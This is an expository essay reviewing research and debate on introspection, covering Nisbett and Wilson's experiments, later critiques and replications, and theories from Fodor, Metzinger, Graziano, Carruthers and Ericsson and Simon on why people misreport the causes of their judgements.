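In another study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and the other half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His looks, accent and mannerisms were essentially the same in both versions, but most students who saw the warm one found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating. Students in both groups strongly denied that their liking for the man had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his looks, accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him.

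People also claimed influences that the researchers could not find. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown in the bath. Some read the whole passage, and others read versions that left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Average ratings of emotional impact differed between versions by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read about the crib said the description had increased the impact. The drowning alone may have brought the ratings so near the top of the scale that a further detail could not raise them.

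In the remaining studies, people overestimated some influences on their judgments and underestimated others, with one partial exception. A power saw outside the room made no detectable difference to how 90 students rated a documentary, but 55% of those who heard it said that it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Other students saw the film out of focus, and most of them correctly said that this had made no difference. When 60 students estimated how people generally behave in an experiment after hearing how one participant behaved, they reported relying moderately on that example, whether they had relied on it heavily or ignored it.

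### Where the answers come from

Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain their own behaviour by judging how plausible a cause would be. Some of the theories they use are explicit rules, such as stopping because the light is changing. Others are assumptions shared across a culture, such as that someone who has just been given flowers will be in a good mood. People also rely on patterns they have noticed in themselves, or think they have, as when a golfer believes he is grouchy whenever he plays badly. If they have no such theory, they look for a stimulus that resembles the response. Someone saddened by a story about a drowned child may name the child's messy crib as a cause, because it is sad too.

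Their example is a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. They suspect that he asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, then quickly checked that his six worst enemies were not in the room. He may have used information that an outsider would lack, but he didn't observe how the guests produced his enjoyment.

If people infer the causes of their own behaviour, we should be able to predict when they will get the cause wrong. They should miss the position or order of the things they are judging, because these seem absurd reasons for liking a nightgown. They should overlook events that did not happen, such as friendly remarks that someone never made. And they should look for causes as large as the effect. Nisbett and Wilson report that insomniacs blamed stress or chronic anxiety and ignored an overheated room or irregular hours. Such a theory can survive for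 years because both bad and good nights can seem to fit it. If the insomniac sleeps badly, he takes it as evidence of how stressful his life is, and if he sleeps well in his worst week, he can conclude that the stress has worn him out.

It should also be possible to predict when people will get the cause right. Someone who dislikes a stranger who has just hit him will correctly give that as the reason. In experiments from the 1950s and 1960s, researchers said "good" or "uh huh" whenever a participant produced a certain kind of word, such as a plural noun, and participants then produced more of them. Early investigators thought that this happened without awareness, but later ones questioned participants more thoroughly and reported that everyone who had learned also knew about the connection. Nisbett and Wilson find this unsurprising, since the "uh huh" was virtually the only thing that happened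 in the room. They point to a 1969 study in which Rosenfeld and Baer disguised the connection. The participant believed that he was the experimenter, while the supposed subject was actually rewarding him, and he showed no awareness of this even under extensive questioning.

The psychologists Smith and Miller objected that a theory cannot be proved wrong if both correct and incorrect reports count in its favour. *In Search of Introspection* (MacCoun, 1983) judges this worrying but not fatal, provided that researchers decide in advance which causes will seem plausible. That seems right, but obvious causes are the ones people would report correctly if they were guessing, and also the ones they would be most likely to notice if they could introspect, so the disguised experiment fits both views. Maier's useless hint is better evidence, because the plausible cause was not the real one.

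The idea owes much to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people learn about their own attitudes partly as an onlooker would, from what they do and the circumstances. A student who writes an essay against his own opinion, for little reward and apparently by choice, may infer from having written it that he partly agrees with it. Bem and McConnell ran an experiment of this kind and asked students afterwards what they had thought a week earlier. The students' opinions had changed substantially, but they reported having held the same views all along. According to MacCoun, Bem even suggested that an attitude may not exist until someone asks for it. Nisbett and Wilson take from him the argument that if participants and outsiders give the same reports, nobody needs to assume that participants have "a fount of privileged knowledge".

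They are less sceptical than Bem in one respect. They accept that each of us has a "great storehouse of private knowledge", including what we are attending to, feeling and planning, and they think we know more about these matters than an observer does. Their doubts are mainly about causes. But their own evidence does not entirely support this division, since the people in Zimbardo's experiment behaved as if the shocks hurt less and did not report that either.

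### What a group result shows about one person

Most of these experiments compare groups, which makes it hard to say who was mistaken. Suppose 100 people learn "ocean-moon" and 20 of them name Tide, when only 10 would have named it otherwise. Even if these numbers are exact and the effect on the group is certain, we cannot tell which ten of the 20 would have said Tide without the cue. If one of the 20 says that she named Tide because her mother uses it and that the words had nothing to do with it, she may be one of those ten, so the experiment has not shown that her denial is false. The same is true of each of the other 19, considered individually.

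It does limit how many of the denials can be true. If all twenty people deny any influence, at least ten of them are wrong, but if only ten deny it, all ten could be right. This assumes that the cue determined the answer for some people and had no effect on others. It might instead have raised everyone's chance of saying Tide from one in ten to one in five. In that case it influenced all twenty, and it is unclear what a correct answer to "was it because of the words?" would be for any of them.

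Nisbett and Wilson also could not tell which people the cues had influenced, so they estimated the number for each target word. They then divided the number of people who reported an influence by this estimate to get an "awareness ratio". In the example above, the estimate is ten, so the ratio would be 40% if four people reported an influence and 150% if fifteen did. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%.

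A ratio above 100% suggests that some people claimed an influence they had not been under. However, a ratio of 100% would not show that anyone was right, since ten people might claim the influence while ten others were affected. The estimates must also have been imprecise, because a rise of ten percentage points among 81 students is about eight people at most, so two or three answers could change a ratio a great deal. The same study contains better evidence. Across the eight words, the cues that students said had influenced them tended not to be the ones that had worked, and the correlation was slightly negative. Eight words are not many, but this comparison doesn't require knowing which individuals the cues affected.

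The problem is less serious when an effect is very large. Suppose that only the three men who mentioned the pill in the pill experiment had reacted to it, and that the other nine took as much current as the comparison group. The three would have had to take about thirteen times as much as that group to bring the average up to four times as much. That is hard to believe, so the pill presumably affected some of the men who thought it had not. The problem is also less serious when nearly everyone reports an influence that has no effect on average. If the messy crib had increased the impact for 86% of readers, the average should have gone up, unless the increases were tiny or the scale had no room for them.

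Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. They deliberately chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the studies do not measure how often people are wrong in daily life. They add that this attempt largely failed, because most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did influence them. They also concede that participants may often have been right to name some other factor as more important than the one under study. The shoppers may have known about the position effect and denied it to avoid looking silly. Adair and Spinner turn this kind of worry into a general objection in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981). They conclude that the experiments do not hold up once one allows for participants responding to what they think the experimenter wants, and that Nisbett and Wilson's review of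 earlier research is selective.

Nisbett and Wilson's most important concession is that people might report accurately if they were interrupted in the middle of a judgement, warned to watch their own thinking, or coached in how to do it. The researchers tried none of these. By their own statement, Nisbett and Wilson have shown only that whatever access people have is not enough for accurate answers to questions asked seconds or minutes later. This is much weaker than the claim that people have no access, and they do not always distinguish the two. For example, they say outright that correct reports are not due to introspection, although the experiments do not rule out that introspection contributes a little.

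### White's objections and the attempt to test individuals

Peter White published one of the more determined replies in 1980. According to MacCoun, White objected that the line between process and product is not fixed, because any process can be divided into smaller ones, each with its own product. He also argued that the researchers had not always asked the questions their analyses assumed, and that averaging across people hid whether each person understood her own judgement. Smith and Miller had already reanalysed one set of data person by person and found small but significant correlations.

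Nisbett replied to the first point in a 1980 book with Lee Ross. They proposed setting aside the word "process" and asking whether a person knows that a particular response of hers depends on a particular feature of the situation. This question is clearer, and researchers can answer it without deciding where processes end.

Several critics also thought it unfair to show each person only one version of a situation, since a student who has met only the cold teacher has nothing to compare him with. Nisbett and Ross answered that "life itself has a between design", meaning that we normally meet a teacher who is either warm or cold, not both. They added that someone who sees every version could work out the influence by watching their own responses change, which would not be introspection. Both points seem fair, but the first partly weakens their case. If ordinary life rarely gives people the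 comparison they need, their mistakes about causes may reflect a shortage of evidence and be a poor measure of how well they can observe their own thinking.

White's experiment let people make that comparison by having each participant read descriptions of 32 fictitious people. Participants rated how much they liked each person and reported how much each piece of information had affected the rating. For each participant separately, White calculated how much the information had actually affected the ratings and compared this with the participant's report. Some participants gave their reports straight after each judgement and others a week later, when they would presumably have forgotten the details. The immediate reports were significantly more accurate on three of the five traits. When White averaged across people, as Nisbett and Wilson had done, the difference disappeared.

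White's apparent evidence that people remember something of the process and lose it within a week has not held up well. *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) describes a reanalysis of his data that found no sign that memory of the process had made reports more accurate. A new version of the experiment with 51 students didn't support the idea either. MacCoun had obtained a similar result with 32 descriptions of his own. He asked some participants to think aloud and others to pay close attention to the task, and collected reports either at once or after a week. The reports were more accurate than chance, but neither the instructions nor the delay significantly affected their accuracy.

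So people know something about which traits sway them, but this knowledge doesn't seem to come from a fresh memory of each judgement. They may simply know what sort of person they like. This fits the view that people rely on general theories, as long as some of those theories are about themselves.

Two diary studies give a less favourable picture. MacCoun reports that Weiss and Brown asked women to record their mood and things that might affect it every day for two months. Edge's *What Is Your Dangerous Idea?* (2006) describes what appears to be the same study, in which Harvard women noted their sleep, health and sexual activity, the weather and the day of the week. At the end the women said how much each factor had mattered, and their answers differed greatly from the weights given by a statistical analysis of their diaries. Wilson and two colleagues repeated the finding in 1982, but asked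 only what had *predicted* mood, since a diary cannot establish causes. Because these studies compare each woman's answers with her own diary, they avoid the problem of the twenty people who said Tide. But the women had to do something close to a mental calculation over sixty days, which is a lot to expect of introspection.

### What a fair test would require

In *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), Newell and Shanks proposed four requirements for any test of whether people are aware of what influences them. They argued that many studies that report unconscious influences do not meet these requirements.

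| Requirement | What it means | A study that may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that don't affect the behaviour, such as embarrassment, should not affect the report | Shoppers may have denied a position effect so as not to look foolish |
| Relevance | The question should be only about information that bears on the behaviour | The stockings, if position acted only through some other judgement |
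| Immediacy | The question should come during the behaviour, if that doesn't alter it, or as soon as possible afterwards | Women summing up two months of moods |
| Sensitivity | The person should have the best conditions for remembering, such as the same cues | Students who had to explain "Tide" before anyone mentioned the word pairs |

The studies from 1977 meet the immediacy requirement fairly well, since the questions usually came within minutes. The word-pair study also partly makes up for its open question by then asking about the pairs directly. Research that Nisbett and Wilson cite from elsewhere, such as the work on how stockbrokers weigh financial indicators, meets the requirements less well. In one such study, 13 stockbrokers' statements about what they relied on correlated only 0.34 with the reliance inferred from their decisions. Newell and Shanks point out that the brokers gave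 these statements once, at the end of a long series of judgements.

People report what influenced them more accurately when the test is better. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment in which Lagnado and colleagues asked people to make predictions from several cues and, after each prediction, to rate how much they had relied on each cue. The ratings correlated strongly with the reliance that the researchers calculated from the predictions. Giving the ratings did not change how well people performed. In a later experiment, Speekenbrink and Shanks changed how useful the cues were as the task went on. Participants changed what they relied on, and their reports changed accordingly. If they had merely been reciting a fixed theory, their reports would have stayed the same.

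Recognition is also easier than recall. Harries and colleagues asked doctors whether they would prescribe drugs, such as cholesterol-lowering ones, to 130 imaginary patients, each described by 13 characteristics. Ten months later they showed each doctor twelve bar charts, one of which represented how much each characteristic had influenced that doctor's own decisions, and asked for the three that looked most like their own. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Although about half missed their own chart, they evidently knew more about their habits than they could have put into numbers.

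These results weaken the claim that people have no insight into their own judgements, and Newell and Shanks also cite later work in which people did better than observers. But learning which cues predict an outcome is deliberate. A participant who decides to rely on one cue knows her own rule, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can report a rule they are following. A shopper choosing among stockings doesn't decide on a rule in this way. Newell and Shanks recommend that future studies direct participants' attention away from the researcher's hypothesis and make less use of such reflective tasks.

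Many of the replies that other researchers published alongside the review welcomed its four requirements. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed that studies of unconscious influence are only as convincing as their measures of awareness, and that these measures are often poor. Uhlmann, in *The Problem of the Null in the Verification of Unconscious Cognition*, discussed a related weakness. Researchers often conclude that participants were unaware because they found no evidence of awareness, but a crude questionnaire can miss awareness that is present.

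The sceptical conclusion met more resistance. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agreed that nobody has established an "intelligent" unconscious, but feared that careless readers would conclude that unconscious influences do not and could not exist. Dijksterhuis and his co-authors, including Holland and Veling (2014), called the review dated and its choice of studies biased. They had a stake in the matter, because the review had questioned both the reliability of an effect Dijksterhuis had reported and his explanation of it. In his study, 60% of people chose the best of several cars after a few minutes of distraction, compared with 25% after careful thought. *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, Shanks and Newell's response, cites a failed attempt by Nieuwenstein and van Rijn to reproduce this benefit under the conditions most likely to bring it out.

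Some of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Several critics held that decisions should be presumed unconscious unless someone shows otherwise. Shanks and Newell start from the opposite assumption, because what people can report about their beliefs often predicts what they do. If you tell someone that you have disconnected a light switch, for example, she will stop pressing it. This is a good reason to think that conscious beliefs affect behaviour, but it doesn't show that people can tell which of their beliefs, or what else, influenced them on a particular occasion.

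The philosophers Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, accept the call for better methods but not the general scepticism about unconscious processes. They point out that an accurate report does not prove that the knowledge in it was conscious when the person decided, or that it led to the decision. In one gambling experiment, players could say which decks of cards were good. They may have said so because they noticed that they liked those decks, in which case the liking had guided their choices and the opinion came afterwards. Shanks and Newell think the evidence from that experiment is against this explanation. But they acknowledge that many tests of awareness may pick up knowledge that people formed only after deciding, and that even when people give a report at the moment of choice, it is hard to show that what they reported caused the choice.

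## Why a mind might be built without a view of its own workings

Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have benefited from knowing that they favoured items on the right, because they could then have corrected for it. If people really do have to guess at the causes of their choices, why would a mind develop this way? Some theorists think a detailed view of its own workings would do a mind little good, or would take more resources than it was worth. Others think the faculty we use to explain ourselves developed for dealing with other people. These accounts concern different parts of the mind, from vision to argument, so more than one could be true.

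### Seeing the result without the correction

When a friend walks away down a corridor, her image on your retina halves in size each time her distance doubles, but she doesn't appear to shrink. Your visual system registers the angle her image takes up, estimates her distance from clues such as the converging lines of the walls, and in effect multiplies the two. You experience only the result, a person of normal height.

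The visual system also corrects for lighting. The light that reaches your eye from a surface is roughly the light falling on it multiplied by the fraction it reflects. White paper in deep shade can send less light to your eye than coal in sunshine, yet the paper looks white and the coal looks black. To produce this result, the visual system has to estimate the lighting and divide the incoming light by that estimate. A dim light on a pale surface and a bright light on a dark one can send exactly the same amount of light to your eye, so the estimate has to rely on assumptions about what the lighting is likely to be.

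The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz called such steps unconscious inferences in his *Handbook of Physiological Optics* (1856–1867, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*). Gigerenzer (2012), in *Unconscious Inferences*, describes them as "smart bets" and retells one of Helmholtz's childhood memories. As a boy in Potsdam, Helmholtz saw people standing in a church tower, took them for dolls and asked his mother to reach up and get them. He had not yet learned to allow for so much distance. Adults make these inferences too and cannot stop making them, so we still see the sun go down even though we know that the earth turns.

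We have more access to the inputs to these corrections than to the corrections themselves. Painters learn to notice how dark white paper is in the shade, and you can see how small your friend's image has become by covering her with your thumb, but nobody has learned to notice the multiplication.

In 1983 the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that perception depends on modules, which are fast, specialised systems that supply thought with information about the world. A module can use little of what a person knows, a limit Fodor called encapsulation. This is why an optical illusion persists after we have learned that it is one. People also have little access to the steps a module takes to reach its result, so they cannot report most of them. For example, people who are played the syllable "ba" while watching a mouth form "ga" often hear "da", and they cannot tell from the sound that their eyes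 contributed to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* calls this inaccessibility the flip side of encapsulation, but a system could have either one without the other. A payroll program might take no instructions from the staff and still print every step of its calculations. Encapsulation saves time and lets us see a snake where we didn't expect one. Inaccessibility needs a different justification, presumably that the rest of the mind could do nothing useful with so many provisional estimates.

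### Why nothing seems to be missing

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger has an explanation of why we don't notice that the earlier stages of perception are hidden from us. The brain builds its representation of a cup in stages, and we can direct our attention only to the last one. Nothing in our experience then indicates that the brain has constructed anything, so we take ourselves to be in direct contact with the cup. Metzinger calls such a representation transparent, because we look through it as we would through a clean window. Other philosophers use the word in almost the opposite sense, calling a mind transparent when its owner can see everything in it.

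A representation can also be opaque, as in a lucid dream, when the dreamer knows that she is dreaming the beach around her. In *What is transparency?* (2005), the philosopher Pierre Livet suspects that Metzinger's concept of transparency combines several different things. We can be sensitive to our own processing without recognising it as processing, for instance when a scene seems to have gaps in it. Having a word on the tip of your tongue may be a similar case from memory, since you can feel that the search has nearly succeeded without learning anything about how it works.

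Metzinger (2018), in *Splendor and misery of self-models*, describes intuitions in much the same way. They have the form "I just know x", and we have no access to what caused them. A diner who just knows that she will like a restaurant has such an intuition. Metzinger's account helps explain why she wouldn't suspect that anything lay behind the feeling, but it doesn't by itself explain why she can't attend to what caused it.

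### A controller needs only a sketch

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a theory of why the brain would describe itself, and why it would do so crudely. He understands attention as a competition between signals for the brain's limited capacity. A sudden noise can win this competition on its own, but the brain can also favour a signal deliberately, as when you listen to one voice at a party. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) propose that the brain controls attention better if it has a simplified model of attention, called an attention schema. In an essay on Gizmodo, Graziano compares this to a general's model armies on a map, which need to show him where his regiments are but wouldn't help him more if the soldiers were more lifelike.

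*Consciousness Engineered* (Graziano, 2016) describes the attention schema as incomplete, much like the brain's rough model of the body. People who rely on it say that they are simply aware of things, and don't mention competing signals. In *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness*, Graziano describes a machine that claims to have subjective awareness and wrongly concludes that this description of itself is literally accurate. Whether or not this explains consciousness, it suggests that someone could sincerely consult a real model of her own mind and still be wrong about how her mind works.

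The theory draws on work by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They showed that, among the regulators that best keep an outcome steady, the simplest always responds to a given state of the system in the same way. Its behaviour is therefore a mapping from states to responses, h: S → R, which can send many states to one response. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees responds the same way to 5 degrees and 15 degrees, which does no harm if the heating has only one setting. A controller therefore only has to register differences that affect what it should do.

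Researchers have tested Graziano's idea in artificial neural networks. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) describes a simulation by Wilterson and Graziano in which a program learned to track a ball in a noisy environment and catch it with a paddle. The program did much better with a simple model of its own attention than without one. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Graziano's group found that networks with an attention schema were better at classifying what other networks were attending to. Their own attention was also easier to classify, and pairs of them did better at painting a scene together, a task that required each to predict the other. The researchers ruled out greater network complexity as the explanation for these results.

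These simulations support the claim that a simple self-model is useful. But to explain why people can report so little, Graziano would also need to show that a detailed self-model would not be more useful.

### What it would cost to watch everything

A more general argument applies to any mind or machine. Suppose a process takes a million steps and a monitor records each one in full. The monitor has to do at least one thing per step, so it needs a million steps of its own and somewhere to store the results. This roughly doubles the system's work. But the monitor's steps are also part of the system, and nothing has recorded them. A second monitor could record them, but that would take another million steps, which would need a third monitor, and so on. A finite brain can't keep adding monitors forever, so the last monitor's steps always go unrecorded.

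Monitoring takes far fewer steps if each monitor only summarizes what it watches. If each needs a tenth as many steps as the process it watches, the total is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + … million steps, or about 1.11 million. In general, if the original process takes n steps and each monitor needs a fraction f of the steps in the process it watches, the total stays under n/(1 − f), provided that f is less than one. In this example, the sixth monitor takes only one step, which is all that is left to watch. So a mind could follow nearly all of its own activity in outline, though never all of it in full.

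This proves that a finite mind cannot separately record everything it does, but not that any particular process has to stay hidden. If one member of a family has to hold the camera, they can't all be in the photograph, but any one of them can be. Programmers who suspect a fault in a program often have the computer log every step. Logging slows the program down, but it can cover whichever part they want to examine. Like Merleau-Ponty's argument about the second body, this one leaves open whether a brain could record how it recognises a face or chooses a restaurant.

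Keeping a full record doesn't always take extra work. Someone who does a long multiplication on paper ends up with all her working in front of her, because she needed each partial result to get the answer. If a mind has to hold on to an intermediate result in order to use it, reporting that result should take very little extra work. We should therefore expect people to be able to report steps they had to keep in mind, and to have much less to say about steps that one part of the brain completes without involving the rest.

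An explanation of why a particular process is hidden must also claim that the benefits of observing it would not have outweighed the drawbacks. This is plausible for the way vision corrects for lighting. It is less plausible for choices, since someone who knows about a bias can try to correct it. Perhaps our ancestors would have gained little from such knowledge, but the benefits and drawbacks are both hard to measure, and one could give a similar explanation for almost anything that people turned out to be unable to report.

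### Reasons for other people

The effort that self-monitoring takes may explain why the diner can't see how she chose a restaurant, but not why she has an answer when someone asks. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think she has an answer because people ask. In *Why do humans reason?*, they argue that the function of reasoning is to produce arguments that persuade other people and to evaluate other people's arguments. In their later book *The Enigma of Reason*, they add that people also reason to justify themselves to others.

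On this view, the diner first reaches her conclusion intuitively, by a process she doesn't observe. If someone asks about it, or might ask, she looks for points in its favour that her listeners would accept. When she finds one that seems good enough, she gives it as her reason, without needing to find out what led her to the conclusion. She has no practice in explaining how she digests an apple, because nobody expects her to justify it.

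Mercier and Sperber point out that people tend to look for arguments that support their own side. This is a fault in someone trying to find the truth alone, but it is to be expected in someone preparing to persuade others, who can look for the counterarguments themselves. Mercier and Sperber also think that people recognise good reasons by intuition. Most people can see that "q" follows from "if p then q" and "p", but have little idea why they find this convincing. So people don't fully observe their own reasoning even when they reason deliberately.

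The theory does not treat reasons as only social display. Mercier and Sperber (2019) deny that showing allegiance is part of the function of reason, because people can do that just as well by wearing a religious or political symbol. People who justify themselves also have some incentive to be accurate. A friend who hears that the diner relied on the reviews will expect her to avoid places with bad reviews, and may take her explanations less seriously if she doesn't.

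### One faculty or two?

Carruthers (2009) argues in *How we know our own minds* that we know our own judgements and decisions by the same means as other people's. We use what psychologists call "mindreading", the faculty that works out what others think and want. He argues that this faculty developed first for understanding other people and that we then turned it on ourselves. It receives perceptions, mental images and inner speech, but not judgements or decisions themselves. It interprets what it receives, together with the person's behaviour and circumstances, and produces a belief such as "I've decided to go home". Because it does this quickly and unconsciously, it seems to the person that she knows her decision directly.

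Suppose the diner silently says "Thai tonight" to herself. According to Carruthers, she is aware of the words and interprets them as a decision, much as she would if a friend had said them. This view goes further than Nisbett and Wilson, who mainly doubted people's reports of causes.

In *Reading One's Own Mind*, the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich say they think we have a separate and very simple mechanism for detecting our own beliefs. They picture a person's beliefs as representations in a box. The mechanism copies one of them, such as "it is raining", inserts it into the frame "I believe that ___", and puts the result back in the box. It does much the same for desires and intentions, but it doesn't detect the processes that produce these states. Nichols and Stich say that such a mechanism "would be trivial to implement". If they are right, the resources it would require give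 us no reason to doubt that we have it.

Nichols and Stich distinguish detecting a mental state from reasoning about it, which they assign entirely to the mindreading faculty. This lets them accept Nisbett and Wilson's results. In their view, the men who denied that the pill had affected them reasoned wrongly about their mental states but may have been right about which states they were in. Carruthers can therefore agree with Nichols and Stich that the diner infers that she chose the restaurant because of its reviews. They disagree about whether she also has to infer that she wants Thai food.

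Experiments by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues suggest that young children can know something without knowing how they learned it. Three-year-olds who were told what was in a drawer often said that they had seen it, and they made similar mistakes about how other people knew things. Four-year-olds tended to answer both kinds of question correctly.

Nichols and Stich object to theories like Carruthers's, which say that people know their own thoughts by interpreting themselves. They point out that people can sit still and say what they are thinking, although an onlooker would have no behaviour to interpret. Gopnik had suggested that people also have some vague inner evidence, which she called "the Cartesian buzz", but Nichols and Stich found this too mysterious to assess. Carruthers is more specific and says that the evidence includes images and inner speech. This is a good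 reply as long as there are enough images and words to interpret. But when Hurlburt asks people to describe their experience at the moment a beeper sounds, some report a definite thought without images or words. Carruthers has to explain these reports as self-interpretation too.

### Autism and schizophrenia

If mindreading and self-monitoring depend on separate mechanisms, illness or injury should sometimes affect one and spare the other. Nichols and Stich think autism affects mindreading and spares self-monitoring. In a 1985 experiment, autistic children with an average age of about 12 mostly failed to work out what someone with a false belief would think, while children with Down's syndrome and a similar mental age did well. Yet Hurlburt and two colleagues found that some autistic adults could describe their own thoughts. One man reported planning his route to an appointment by picturing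 himself walking down a street near Euston station.

That study had only three participants, and all of them could pass simple mindreading tests, so they had not lost the faculty altogether. The one who had nothing to report when the beeper sounded was also the weakest at mindreading, as Carruthers would expect. Nichols and Stich reply that this man could discuss his current experience in interviews, and that someone with little interest in mental states may not mention them, just as someone who knows nothing about birds may not mention a rare one.

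Carruthers once cited an experiment in which autistic children handled plastic chocolate. They correctly said it looked like chocolate but kept trying to eat it. Nichols and Stich point out that children who could not detect their own experiences should have had trouble saying how it looked, rather than knowing what it was. This criticism of the earlier argument was fair, but it doesn't count against Carruthers's 2009 theory, which allows that people can introspect how things look.

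Nichols and Stich find the opposite pattern in some people with schizophrenia, who feel that an outside force is moving their bodies or removing their thoughts. One patient spoke of being a puppet on "cosmic strings". These patients answer questions about other people's minds quite well, but Nichols and Stich suggest that their monitoring mechanism no longer detects their own intentions. One of Hurlburt's patients could describe his experiences only until his symptoms appeared.

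Carruthers disputes that cases like these require a second mechanism, and there is a plausible alternative explanation, at least for movement. The brain normally predicts how a movement will feel and compares the prediction with the actual sensation, which helps to explain why we can't tickle ourselves. If this comparison goes wrong, a patient's own movement may feel as if someone else caused it, even if he never had a special mechanism for detecting intentions.

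More recent experiments have tested whether people use mindreading to judge their own accuracy. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (Nicholson, Williams and colleagues, 2020), which Carruthers co-wrote, reports that autistic children and adolescents did worse than others when they had to make such judgements explicitly. Adults without autism were also worse at these judgements while doing a second task that required mindreading. The researchers then tried other second tasks to check whether distraction alone was responsible.

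Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, asked people to bet on their own answers and got a more mixed result. People with more autistic traits judged their accuracy less well, but adults diagnosed with autism did as well as a comparison group, though more slowly. These studies give Carruthers some support. However, judging whether an answer is right takes more than knowing that one believes it, and Nichols and Stich could treat such judgments as reasoning about one's own mind.

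### Predictions that could separate the accounts

| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor's modules | Training will not let people report the intermediate steps of vision or speech perception | People who learn to report those steps accurately |
| Metzinger's transparency | Someone who could attend to the earlier stages would stop taking the result for the thing itself | Someone who attends to them and notices no difference |
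| Graziano's attention schema | Without the schema, attention continues but the brain controls it less well | Equally good control without any model of attention |
| Mercier and Sperber on reasons | The reasons people give will depend on what their audience would accept | The same reasons for every audience, even when they fail to convince |
| Carruthers's self-interpretation | Misleading behaviour or inner speech can make people wrong about what they currently think | Reliable reports of thoughts that leave no sensory evidence |
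| Nichols and Stich's monitor | People can detect their current beliefs even if they are bad at mindreading | Self-knowledge that always declines along with mindreading |

Graziano's prediction has some support in people. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* cites a 2016 study by Webb, Kean and Graziano in which people's deliberate control of attention changed when their model of it was disrupted.

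Mistakes people make about their own beliefs are harder to use to decide between Carruthers's account and that of Nichols and Stich. Nichols and Stich allow that the mindreading faculty can also produce statements of the form "I believe that p", and they leave open which mechanism prevails when the two conflict, so they could attribute almost any mistake to mindreading. Accurate reports would be more informative, if researchers could establish that the person had no words, images or behaviour to interpret.

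The two theories make similar predictions about thoughts that people put into words. Under either theory, someone doing a sum in her head who silently says "carry the two" should be able to report those words if she is asked before she forgets them.

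## The view that reports are accurate when asked for in the right way

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defend self-reports by arguing that people can usually say what they are attending to, and that psychologists got bad answers by asking about things their subjects had not attended to. For example, someone who silently says "carry the two" while doing arithmetic can report it because she was attending to those words a moment earlier. Ericsson and Simon treat a person's words as behaviour that a theory of her thinking has to explain, like her eye movements or response times. They don't claim that people have a special view of their own minds.

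Even psychologists who dismissed self-reports relied on some of them. Researchers ask people to state the solution to a problem, not just to raise a hand when they have solved it, because it is hard to see how someone could state the solution without having found it. Ericsson and Simon extend this reasoning to the intermediate steps. Someone asked whether she used any subgoals can easily say "yes" without remembering any, but if she describes a particular subgoal without prompting, and it fits both the problem and her moves, she probably remembered it.

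### What passes through short-term memory

In their model, short-term memory holds what a person is attending to, perhaps four familiar items at once. New items soon push out old ones. Long-term memory holds far more, but a person needs eight to ten seconds to store a new item there, and when she looks for it later she may retrieve the wrong one. She can directly report what is in short-term memory. Afterwards she can report only what she stored and can find again, and she cannot remember anything that never entered short-term memory. Recognising a familiar face, for example, may take a tenth of a second, and only the result enters short-term memory.

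This explains Miller's example of the mother's maiden name without implying that all thinking is hidden. People who recall the name at once have nothing else to report, but those who have to try one cue after another can describe the cues. On this account, the man who remembered his mother's maiden name by first recalling his uncle's name was reporting a real step.

Ericsson and Simon use the example of someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head by the usual school method while saying whatever comes to mind.

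| Step | What she might say | What she could not report |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 5 = 35 | "Thirty-five, carry three" | How she found 35 |
| 7 × 4 = 28, and 28 + 3 = 31 | "Thirty-one, so three hundred and fifteen" | How she found 28 |
| 10 × 45 = 450 | "Four hundred and fifty" | How the rule for multiplying by ten came to mind |
| 315 + 450 = 765 | "Seven hundred and sixty-five" | How she recalled that 1 and 5 make 6 |

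An experimenter can check someone's report of how she multiplied 45 by 17 against her behaviour. If she forgot to add the carried three when multiplying 45 by 7, she would get 285 instead of 315, and a final answer of 735 instead of 765. Someone who multiplied 45 by 20 and subtracted 135 would get the right answer but would mention 900 along the way.

With practice, people stop attending to the intermediate steps of a task and can no longer report them. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but leaves fewer of its intermediate results available. An expert may therefore have less to say than a beginner about how she does a task.

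Ericsson and Simon also distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much a person must do before speaking. At Level 1 the thought is already in words and she says them. At Level 2 she has to put something, such as an image, into words, which may slow her down but shouldn't change how she solves the problem. At Level 3 she has to select, infer or explain, and they expect this to change her thinking. For example, a driver who has agreed to call out every hazard must keep checking what he sees against that request. Someone asked why she began with the 7 has to find a reason, which she may not have thought of while doing the sum.

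They cite experiments with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. In 1962 Gagné and Smith had some people give a reason for every move while they practised. These people later solved a harder version in fewer moves than people who had practised without giving reasons. Wilder and Harvey found that stating reasons silently also reduced the number of moves, so the improvement seems to come from having to find reasons rather than from speaking. The reasons people gave may have been true of the moves they made, but they would probably have made different moves without the instruction to give reasons.

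### The reply to Nisbett and Wilson

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can know things about their current states and many intermediate results of their thinking, and Ericsson and Simon place exactly this information in short-term memory.

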